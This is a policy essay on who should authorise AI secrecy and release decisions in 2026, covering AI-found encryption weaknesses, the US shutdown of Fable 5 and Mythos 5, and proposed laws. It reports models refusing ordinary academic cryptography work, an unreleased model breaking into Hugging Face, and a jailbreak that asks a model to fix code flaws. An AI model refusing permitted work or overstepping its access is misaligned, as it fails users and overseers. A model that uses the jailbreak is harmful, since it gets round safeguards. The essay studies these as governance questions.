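A case in December 2026 tested these positions, because the facts were dangerous to publish. On 2 December three US federal bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some current methods of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice on the same day described a "significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

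Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses don't pose an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

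The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The statement doesn't name an affected method or mention the most disputed part of the story. The *New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. Private talks had been going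 on since the summer. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). So members of the public could not tell whether their government had tried to stop the research, let alone judge whether it should have.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes careful disclosure from slower discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, supports withholding details while experts assess a threat and prepare a defence. But she thinks codes earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies. A pause might therefore leave defenders unaware of a weakness that an adversary had already found. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't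 depend on this. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) takes a similar view.

The joint statement cites Goldwasser to defend continuing the research. Her argument is a good reason to continue, but it does not settle how long the companies may keep quiet or who should decide that.

### How good was the case for secrecy?

The case for keeping the methods secret easily meets Saunders's demand for a specific threat. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. Unlike a browser maker, the companies can't fix the weaknesses in encryption with a software update. Everyone who uses an affected encryption method has to replace it, which can take years.

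The case for hiding the dates is weaker. Rivals might learn from exact dates how quickly the models are improving, but critics would also learn how long the companies and the government kept quiet, which is one of the first things they would want to know. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) sorts the companies' claims into those a reader can check and those a reader must take on trust. It finds that the statement reveals who made the discoveries but almost nothing about what they are.

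The joint statement contains no cryptographic hashes, though Anthropic published them for the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Including hashes would have made the claims easier to check later.

Saunders's minimum is harder to meet. The three parties known to have shaped the disclosure all had something at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in continuing to develop their models. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may gain from a weakness that stays secret. People in other countries use the same mathematics to protect their bank accounts, but the statement mentions no government except the US government.

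Independent experts could have taken part. In November, researchers discussed a different set of Anthropic's findings at a closed meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the company published them, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Those findings concerned attacks that would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build. Even so, a cryptic social media post by an Anthropic researcher started rumours that the company had broken encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

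The confusion is partly evidence against Habryka's view. The post did cause misunderstanding, as he expects public statements to do, but most of the wild speculation was about what officials and companies had left unexplained. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Careful outsiders also had little information. On 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to suspect that AI companies were not keeping encryption breakthroughs secret. A week later, two of them announced that they were withholding findings.

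Secrecy also harmed people whom the companies could have consulted about the remedy. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) reports that AI models had begun refusing ordinary academic work that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier, and that Anthropic had just announced sweeping new restrictions. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears a catastrophe for public research. As with Fable 5, the companies could have shown the affected researchers a draft of the restrictions without telling them what the models had found.

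### Was there time to ask?

Lack of time is a poor excuse in this case. If the private talks began in the summer, the companies and the government had nearly as long as the six months Cambridge worked on its genetic research law. The most serious discoveries may have come later, but the companies are withholding the dates.

Some of the relevant questions also involved no secrets. Without being told the name of a method, people could have discussed how long a company may keep quiet about a weakness it can't repair alone, which governments it should tell, and whether it should keep looking for more weaknesses. They would have needed an expert to explain what happens when encryption fails, including the risk that someone records private messages now and reads them years later.

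Asking can itself reveal something, though. If OpenAI suddenly commissioned a poll about broken encryption, observers would guess why. A developer can avoid this by asking about a dozen cases every six months, whether or not any of them has happened. One might involve encryption, another a model that designs viruses, and another a model that escapes from its test environment. Observers then couldn't tell from the timing of a poll which cases were real.

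Five designs seem practical enough to consider. They give up different things.

| Design | Speed once a case arises | What it keeps secret | Authority it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules agreed in advance** | Immediate, if a rule fits | All the details of the case | As much as the process that wrote the rules had |
| **Standing citizens' panel** | Days or weeks | Some details, if members promise confidentiality | More than the company alone; binding only if someone makes it so |
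| **Cleared independent reviewers** | Days | Nearly everything | Independent judgement, but no public permission |
| **Delayed publication of reasons** | No delay | Everything until the agreed date | None beforehand; accountability later |
| **Tiered global consultation** | Months for the first results, years for the full process | Nothing, because it covers general principles | Potentially the broadest, but limited at first |

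### Rules agreed in advance

OpenAI once had the kind of discussion that Saunders recommends, but only among its own staff. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, didn't specify whether the company would release a system it knew to be at the Critical level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical systems unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. It didn't class a model as Critical in cybersecurity until September 2026. The public could have joined the discussion at any time in between, when OpenAI had no such model to keep secret and no launch that consultation would delay.

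Anthropic's handling of cryptographic findings suggests a rule that the public could have debated. In July 2026 it published two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a simplified version of a very common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in use. In December, when some methods in use were affected, the company held back. A written rule might be to publish findings that threaten nobody yet, and otherwise to first tell those who can fix the problem, with a limit on how long everyone else must wait.

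Such a rule may not fit the case that arises. Anthropic's policy, for example, didn't cover the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. The rule should name a default for unexpected cases, such as holding the model back until independent reviewers have seen the evidence. People may also answer a hypothetical question differently than they would if the danger were real. A developer could test this by publishing the facts of a few past cases and asking a new group about them.

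### Panels and reviewers

A standing panel would save the time organisers spend recruiting people and teaching them the basics. Random selection is well established. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has documented close to 600 public deliberations by randomly selected people over 20 years (Fortune, 2023). Panel members could learn about cybersecurity and biology in their first months and then meet at short notice. They might grow close to the company's staff over time, so they would need fixed terms.

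The usual objection to showing a panel secret evidence is that someone will leak it. Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. If 20 employees know, the chance of a leak is about 18%, and adding a 12-member panel raises it to about 28%. If 200 employees already know, the panel raises the chance only from 87% to 88%. So the objection is strong when very few employees know the secret and weakens as more of them learn it. A developer could also reduce the risk by telling the panel much less than its staff know.

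The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that such panels appeal to an implausible hope of removing power from democracy. A panel has no voters behind it and can't strike or sue, so a company can ignore its advice unless a law or contract makes the advice binding.

Cleared reviewers suit decisions that involve the most dangerous facts. They could have examined the encryption findings in days and judged whether the planned silence was too long. But it matters who picks them. Saunders describes how OpenAI once made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions, and points out that the company could have dismissed and then silenced a dissenter on its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo this arrangement. Outside reviewers would need the right to publish their conclusion, and how many of them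 disagreed, without the company's consent. This would also make Habryka's small circle more transparent to people outside it.

### Reasons published later

Delayed publication is the easiest design to add, because it needn't slow the decision. On the day a company decides to keep something secret, it writes down its reasons, the alternatives it rejected and the people it consulted. It gives a copy to an outside body and publishes a hash of the record, so that others can detect any later changes. Later it publishes the record itself.

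Choosing the date is difficult. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their encryption findings as soon as their own systems were safe, hospitals and governments that take longer to secure theirs would still be exposed. But the companies might never publish if they waited for everyone. One solution is to set a final date at the start and let only the outside body extend it, with a public explanation each time. The December statement sets no date for publishing anything more.

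Publishing the reasons for a decision later does not give the public a say in the original decision. It may still improve the decision, because an executive who knows that outsiders will read her reasons in two years has a motive to find good ones.

### Landemore's global consultation

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would ask about AI as a whole: what people want it to do, what nobody should ever allow it to do and who should govern it. She would prefer several years of discussion in person, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be time, she proposes to start online and add slower stages:

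1. AI models interview a very large number of people, perhaps hundreds of millions, through services such as ChatGPT. Within months they produce a short draft of widely shared principles, with regional differences left visible.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Citizens' assemblies around the world, with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly, which can ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

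If time runs out, there is at least a first draft. The first two stages look technically feasible. According to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels compares Landemore's second stage to Engaged California, a state platform where residents are already discussing AI's effects on work and society.

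Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since the people who use AI services may not represent everyone. But she points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. This suggests that the draft could also be corrected over time, but women took generations to win the vote, and a developer that relied on the draft next year would be using it before its unrepresentativeness had been corrected.

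Landemore's plan also couldn't have answered a question like December's on its own. A principle that most of the world accepts is likely to be very general, which is Habryka's worry about large audiences. "AI companies must not endanger people's private data" would win wide support but leave open whether to disclose a weakness in March or September. The plan would be more useful as a source for the rules that panels and reviewers apply. Landemore expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite against those who break it.

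The most awkward feature is the role of the companies. Landemore and a co-author had earlier argued in *We need to democratize AI* that AI was too important to leave to either corporations or governments. She now asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to start the process, because no government is moving fast enough, and wants the United Nations to ensure the companies don't end up owning it. Downes (2026) thinks this falls far short of a solution and objects to asking the companies for help. One Project's *How to Make AI* also proposes a global assembly, but would give the public governing shares in powerful AI companies as well. That would be much harder to achieve, though it would leave participants less dependent on a chief executive's goodwill.

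### Who writes the question?

A company can get the answer it wants by choosing the words, and secrecy makes this easier because fewer people can object to them. Two accurate questions about the encryption findings would probably get very different results:

- Should American companies keep looking for weak encryption, so that defenders can replace it before foreign adversaries find the same flaws?
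- Should companies be free to develop AI that could expose your bank account, without telling you what it has found?

Hypothetical cases allow a subtler version of the same trick. Saunders recalls that during the argument over OpenAI's framework, a senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to deploy a Critical system. Almost anyone can imagine one if it is strange enough. But someone who would release such a model to stop a pandemic might still not want OpenAI to decide alone when an ordinary product launch justifies releasing one. A fair set of cases would include ordinary ones and cover who should decide as well as what they should do.

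In Landemore's first stage, a company's own model would ask the questions, choose the follow-ups and summarise the answers, which adds another risk. She cites an *Economist* investigation that found that 25 leading models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries surveyed, and tended to flatten moral differences. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control them all. An independent university could reduce the risk further by writing its own summary from the original answers, with names removed.

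The company's critics should help write the questions, as they should for an ordinary poll. For secret cases, the cleared reviewers could check that the hypothetical version matches the real one in every way that matters to the choice. The organisers could also test two wordings, each on half of the participants. If the results differed widely, the company shouldn't quote either as the public's view.

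## Could a government or an independent body supply the authority instead?

Many people who distrust AI companies and don't think polls can settle whether to release a model want an elected government to decide. A government has several advantages over a company's own committee: voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and its laws bind every developer, so the others no longer have to keep up with the least careful one. But a government can act through a statute that legislators debated for months or through a letter that arrives on a Friday evening, and in 2026 the US government mostly did the latter.

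Winning an election gives a president only the powers that the law attaches to the office. So for each intervention, we should ask whether officials published rules beforehand, whether they gave reasons, whether the people affected could appeal, and whether Congress had backed the power.

| Action in 2026 | Published rules | Reasons | Appeal | Backing from Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive order on screening models**, 2 June | Yes, in outline | Cybersecurity | Little need, since companies could decline | No new law |
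| **Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5**, 12 June | No threshold for models | Mostly verbal, and only to the company | Private negotiation | A general export law, which may not fit |
| **Threat against slowing down**, September | No | Keeping development fast | Only in court, after a charge | No |
| **White House accord**, 29 September | Yes, on one page | Public fears about AI | Nothing to appeal, since it is voluntary | No |

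### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first big conflict was about how the government could use a model, not whether a company could release one. In February the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

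The department had the better claim to decide what American forces may do. Voters can punish a president for a bad war, whereas a supplier that writes its own conditions into military contracts gains a say in defence policy without a public mandate. But requiring only that uses be "lawful" was a weak limit. Anthropic would have had little reason to object if it had thought the law already ruled out both uses. Abiri proposes that public institutions set the limits, which is better than leaving them to the department or its supplier. If Congress passed a statute on when a weapon may fire without a person's approval, legislators would have to defend it in public, and it would apply to whichever company sold the model.

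Deciding how soldiers may use a tool is also different from making a particular company supply it. A printer can turn down a political party's leaflets even though they are legal, and the party can find another printer. The department could have bought a different model. The supply-chain label went further, because it discourages other government contractors from using the supplier. A company that expects this kind of treatment may agree to things it thinks are dangerous.

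The Stimson Center notes that the government's new interest in reviewing models came soon after the dispute, and that this timing raised concerns that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies that didn't comply.

### Ten days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", through which federal agencies could spend up to 30 days screening certain frontier models before they went on sale. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the framework was voluntary for companies and that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing. He considered it a step in the right direction. The framework gave companies a known procedure with a time limit, but they could ignore it.

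Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, and that the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

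The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon had reported it to senior White House officials. The method was apparently to give Fable 5 some code and ask it to fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the few flaws it turned up were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

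The technical dispute bears on whether anyone could have met the government's demand. According to *AI #173* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable 5 returned. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this was impossible. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaw was and attack systems that still have it. A safeguard that reliably prevented this would also stop the model from repairing code.

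But Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own model. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the company had refused to patch the jailbreak. Krikorian notes that the public record doesn't show who was right. He says there was no published threshold, no technical finding, no way to contest the order's scope and no independent review. He also reports that the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while officials carried out the order.

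### Was the shutdown justified anyway?

A bad procedure can still produce a good decision, and the journalist Robert Wright argued that this one might have. In his newsletter, Nonzero, he tentatively defended the suspension while warning about the power behind it. He was less concerned about software flaws than that someone would use Fable 5 to design a disease more contagious and lethal than COVID-19. Fable 5 had safeguards against this, but people have often gotten around such safeguards, and a well-known hacker reported early progress against Fable's within days of its release. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, another look is well worth a few weeks' delay.

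That is a good argument for some kind of pause, but the government isn't known to have made it. The government's evidence concerned hacking, where the case for a shutdown was weaker. Krikorian cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. That week, Chinese companies also released capable models that anyone could download. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless because it took a tool away from defenders without removing the danger. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release of Firefox.

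The strongest complaint is about the standard for recalling a model. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no company could launch a new one, since nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. The government didn't apply that standard to other developers, and without a written threshold it didn't have to explain why.

### How access came back

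Anthropic's staff flew to Washington to negotiate. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments and that access began to return on 1 July. DW, citing a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen, reports that the commitments included looking for security risks and dealing with them before others found them.

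According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That aim is broader than safety, because a safe model could still conflict with some American interest, such as selling more of a competitor's product. Anthropic's written assurances to the government were still unpublished when Wright wrote in early July, so customers couldn't tell what the company had promised in order to get its product back.

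OpenAI then accepted a government decision to delay GPT-5.6. The news site Transformer called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. Wright likes the idea of such a regime but not this one, in which only unnamed sources publicly identified the two White House offices that had reportedly made the decision.

The June order therefore put a release under outside control without adding much outside authority. The government could enforce its decision, but the decision had many of the faults that critics find in a company's. A few people made it quickly, using evidence that they didn't publish and that nobody independent checked.

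### A threat and an accord

The administration stopped a release in June, but in September it threatened companies for being too cautious. Austin reports that Trump warned frontier developers they would face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they slowed their work down.

If a government can forbid releases, a model comes out only when both the company and the government are willing, so either can stop a dangerous one. A government power to punish delays instead takes away the company's own ability to stop. OpenAI's president signed an agreement with Trump at the White House the day after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, so the threat evidently didn't cover every act of restraint. But no published rule specified which delays were acceptable, and a cautious executive might not want to risk one.

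That agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed it, as did Elon Musk of xAI. Under its main promises, described in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company would set up strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. The one-page text says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody could enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

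The accord at least had a published text, and the White House followed it up in October by setting up a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor could catch a company breaking its own rules. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the findings go to its board, the public still depends on the company to act.

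Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed the morning after the signing that his agency had been investigating several signatories for weeks. Days later, Trump appointed him to the force that manages relations with the same companies. Austin thinks this leaves the administration free to approve self-regulation it likes and threaten antitrust action against any it dislikes. Even if Ferguson does nothing improper, a company negotiating with the force has to wonder whether disagreeing will affect the investigation.

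### What the bills in Congress would change

Laws could fix many of these faults. Senator Adam Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and must not repeat the mistake. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare his proposal with two others. All three proposals, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

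| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet | The least prescriptive |
| **MONITOR Act**, from Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval | A full licensing system |
| **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards | Liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

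The MONITOR Act comes closest to full authorization. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That would be a large improvement if the regulator had to apply published criteria, because a company could see in advance what it had to show and a court could check whether the regulator had followed the rules.

The revised FRONTIER Act might leave a gap, because a power to block models that isn't tied to binding standards could work much like the June order, with officials deciding case by case what counts as too dangerous. The regulator could avoid this by publishing its own thresholds, but a future regulator might not.

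The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of these proposals and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would cover both the models a company sells and those it uses only internally. Covering internal models would have mattered at OpenAI, whose unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises civil penalties, due process and emergency powers limited to serious and immediate danger. In it, Beyer says the sponsors are seeking input from "experts and safety leaders". They have good reason to consult experts, but the public's role would be limited to electing the legislators who do so.

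A different design would require officials to persuade a judge. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A court hearing would have given Anthropic the written evidence and independent decision-maker it lacked in June. But an attack that killed 20 hospital patients and caused $300 million in damage wouldn't meet the bill's threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

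### The states move first

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a further package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Another California bill would place independent safety auditors inside AI companies (PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

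These bills may conflict with federal law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft in Congress that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The original FRONTIER Act would also have overridden some new state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

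### The companies' own Standards Authority

Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without waiting for legislation, are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a developer-funded body that will coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and the new body has no such overseer.

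The authority could still reduce the unilateralist's curse if, for example, three developers saw one another's test results and held back any model that one of them found alarming. But three competitors who agree have no more right to endanger a stranger than one of them has. They also share an interest in rules that are cheap for them and expensive for newcomers.

Congress could give the body the supervision it lacks. Under the FRONTIER or MONITOR Act, for example, a regulator might accept the body's tests only if outsiders ran them and the regulator could reject the results. A public agency would then give permission, relying on the industry's expertise.

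### Decision registers

A more modest idea is a public register, in which a developer or government agency would have to file an entry whenever it released, restricted or withdrew a frontier model for safety reasons. The entry would name the person who decided, summarize the evidence, and state the rule they applied, the alternatives they rejected, how to object and when they would review the decision.

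On the evening of 12 June, an accurate register entry for the shutdown would have given a date and a legal power but left several fields blank. One advantage of a register is that such gaps are embarrassing. It would also let people compare decisions, so a reader could compare the evidence against Fable 5 with the evidence on GPT-5.5 and ask why only one of them went offline. Officials could withhold dangerous details and publish them later, but they couldn't hide the decision itself.

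A register doesn't give anyone permission, and it depends on honest entries. If companies filled it in voluntarily, they would probably write far more about a model they had withheld for safety than about one they had rushed. A law could require companies to answer the same questions about both, with penalties for false answers. Even then, a register would mainly help journalists, researchers and courts hold decision-makers to account afterwards.

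### Constitutions that the public writes

Abiri's proposal would give citizens a larger role. He wants ordinary people to deliberate on the principles that govern AI models, so that the public writes documents like Claude's constitution instead of a company's staff. He would add "AI courts", whose rulings on particular cases would show how to apply general principles. For example, the principle "respect privacy" gives little guidance on whether a model should help the police search a million people's messages. A series of reasoned rulings could gradually settle the question, just as ordinary courts work out how old constitutions apply to new cases.

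A publicly written constitution works well for setting rules about what a model will do. It could have settled the limits on military surveillance more legitimately than either Anthropic or the Pentagon, and a public author probably wouldn't have approved Fable 5's hidden safeguard. It works less well for release decisions, because whether a model is too dangerous to sell depends on test results that change every few months, and a constitution can't contain them. But it could say who must approve a release and how much risk they may accept.

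The difficulty is making a publicly written constitution binding. Anthropic's 2023 experiment showed that a thousand Americans can write usable principles, but the company remained free to ignore most of them. If Congress required developers to follow one, the text would have legal force, but Congress could also change it after the next election. That is less of a defect than it seems, because the public must be able to revise its rules to fully govern itself.

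### The case against a government veto

Even a well-drafted law could fail. Critics have four main worries, and the events of 2026 give some support to each.

A regulator may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Anthropic has already written a threshold for blocking its own products, and Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, says that regulated parties tend to set standards they can meet. The government also has its own interests. It uses these models, reportedly including Mythos for offensive operations against other countries, and it credits spending on data centres with raising economic growth. Clayton leads the force that oversees the developers and also heads the intelligence agencies, which have obvious uses for what the developers build. The remedy is to give Clayton's two jobs to different people and publish the evidence, though neither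 step guarantees independence.

**Political misuse.** Wright worries that a president who can keep a model off the market while the government uses it could spy on opponents or flood social media with persuasive bots, and that nobody outside government would have an equally good model to detect it. He found no evidence that Trump had done this, but during the shutdown the government had access to Mythos while the public had access to neither model. This is the most serious objection, because a company can lose its licence for abusing its position, whereas a government that abuses its licensing power also controls the police. Wright concludes that Congress should design the limits on this power and perhaps help to operate it. It might also help if a ban on sale suspended the government's own use, except for testing and urgent repairs.

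Congress is slow. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during a Senate recess that lasted until 14 September. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if the new Congress passed it on its first day, 3 January 2027, those provisions wouldn't apply until July 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so for a year and a half the government would have the law's bluntest power without most of the standards meant to guide its use.

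A regulator can also be slow once the law applies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, warns that a testing requirement is only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. It suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

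Requiring a regulator's approval would block some good releases, even if the regulator were fast. Suppose the developer and the regulator each have a 10% chance of misjudging a model, independently of each other. If both must approve, the chance that a harmful model gets through falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks a beneficial model rises from 10% to 19%. That trade-off is worthwhile when a mistaken release could cause a disaster and a mistaken refusal means a delay of a few months, but not for a slightly better chatbot, so a licensing law should cover only the most dangerous models.

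An American veto doesn't bind a Chinese company. The Stimson Center cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, which seems acceptable. A year-long ban would achieve much less, since people could download a similar model before it ended. Foreign competition is therefore a strong argument against long bans but only a weak one against short reviews. During a short review, defenders could also use the restricted model to fix software before a similar one could be downloaded.

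None of these objections makes the company a better final judge. Companies are slow to publish bad news, they lobby, and they have rivals too. But together the objections are reasons to prefer a narrow power, with a short deadline, written criteria and a court to hear appeals, over the general discretion that officials used in June.

### People with no vote in Washington

The June order gave foreigners a poor example of democratic control of AI. It treated everyone without American citizenship as a risk, including people who lived in the United States and had helped to build the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, one that requires AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable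 5, for example, would have lost access overnight because of a decision by a government its patients could not vote out.

Foreigners can also suffer from what the American government allows. If an American regulator approves a model and a criminal uses it to attack the same hospital, other people's representatives have accepted that risk for the patients. On the all-affected principle, an American licence therefore provides only partial authority. It may be good authority over Americans, and people in Lyon are still better off with it than with no control at all, but they haven't consented to the risk.

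Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their markets, as the European Union does, though this won't stop an attacker who uses the model elsewhere. They can also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so British officials had information about the model but no veto. The Stimson Center expects some countries to react to the shutdown by avoiding American AI altogether, probably in favour of Chinese systems. Switching would give those countries a different supplier without giving their citizens any more control over it.

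Without waiting for a treaty, Congress could require the regulator to give foreign deaths the same weight as American ones, warn other governments about serious dangers and let foreign users challenge a withdrawal. A regulator that answers to American voters would still have a reason to favor them when it had to choose between them and foreigners. A treaty among the countries where the main developers and their users live would be fairer, but it would take much longer, and each country that could block it would make it harder to finish.

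### Does a lawful decision still need reasons?

If Congress passes a good law and a regulator approves a model, the developer might say that it owes nobody a further explanation because the public has already spoken through its representatives.

A regulator's approval would settle some questions. If the regulator has decided that a 1-in-10,000 risk of a serious accident is acceptable, the company doesn't have to justify that decision again to every critic. But a law that permits a release usually doesn't require one, and it leaves many choices to the developer. Nothing stopped Anthropic from hiding Fable 5's limit on AI research, but the company still owed its customers a better explanation than a passage on page 13. A licensed developer could also choose which firms get early access, withdraw a model that hospitals depend on, or launch the day before a holiday. The approval wouldn't justify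 these choices, because the regulator didn't make them.

The regulator also relies on the developer's evidence. If the public can't see the developer's main reasons, it can't judge whether the regulator checked the evidence carefully or took it on trust, so voters won't be able to correct a mistake at the next election.

When the law requires a decision, most of the burden of justifying it shifts to the government. Anthropic disagreed with the order to cut off foreigners, so it didn't have to defend it, but it did owe an explanation of its own part. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. American customers therefore needed to know why they had lost access too. Anthropic told them that evening, distinguishing the government's order from its own decision and giving the evidence it had seen and its reasons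 for disagreeing.

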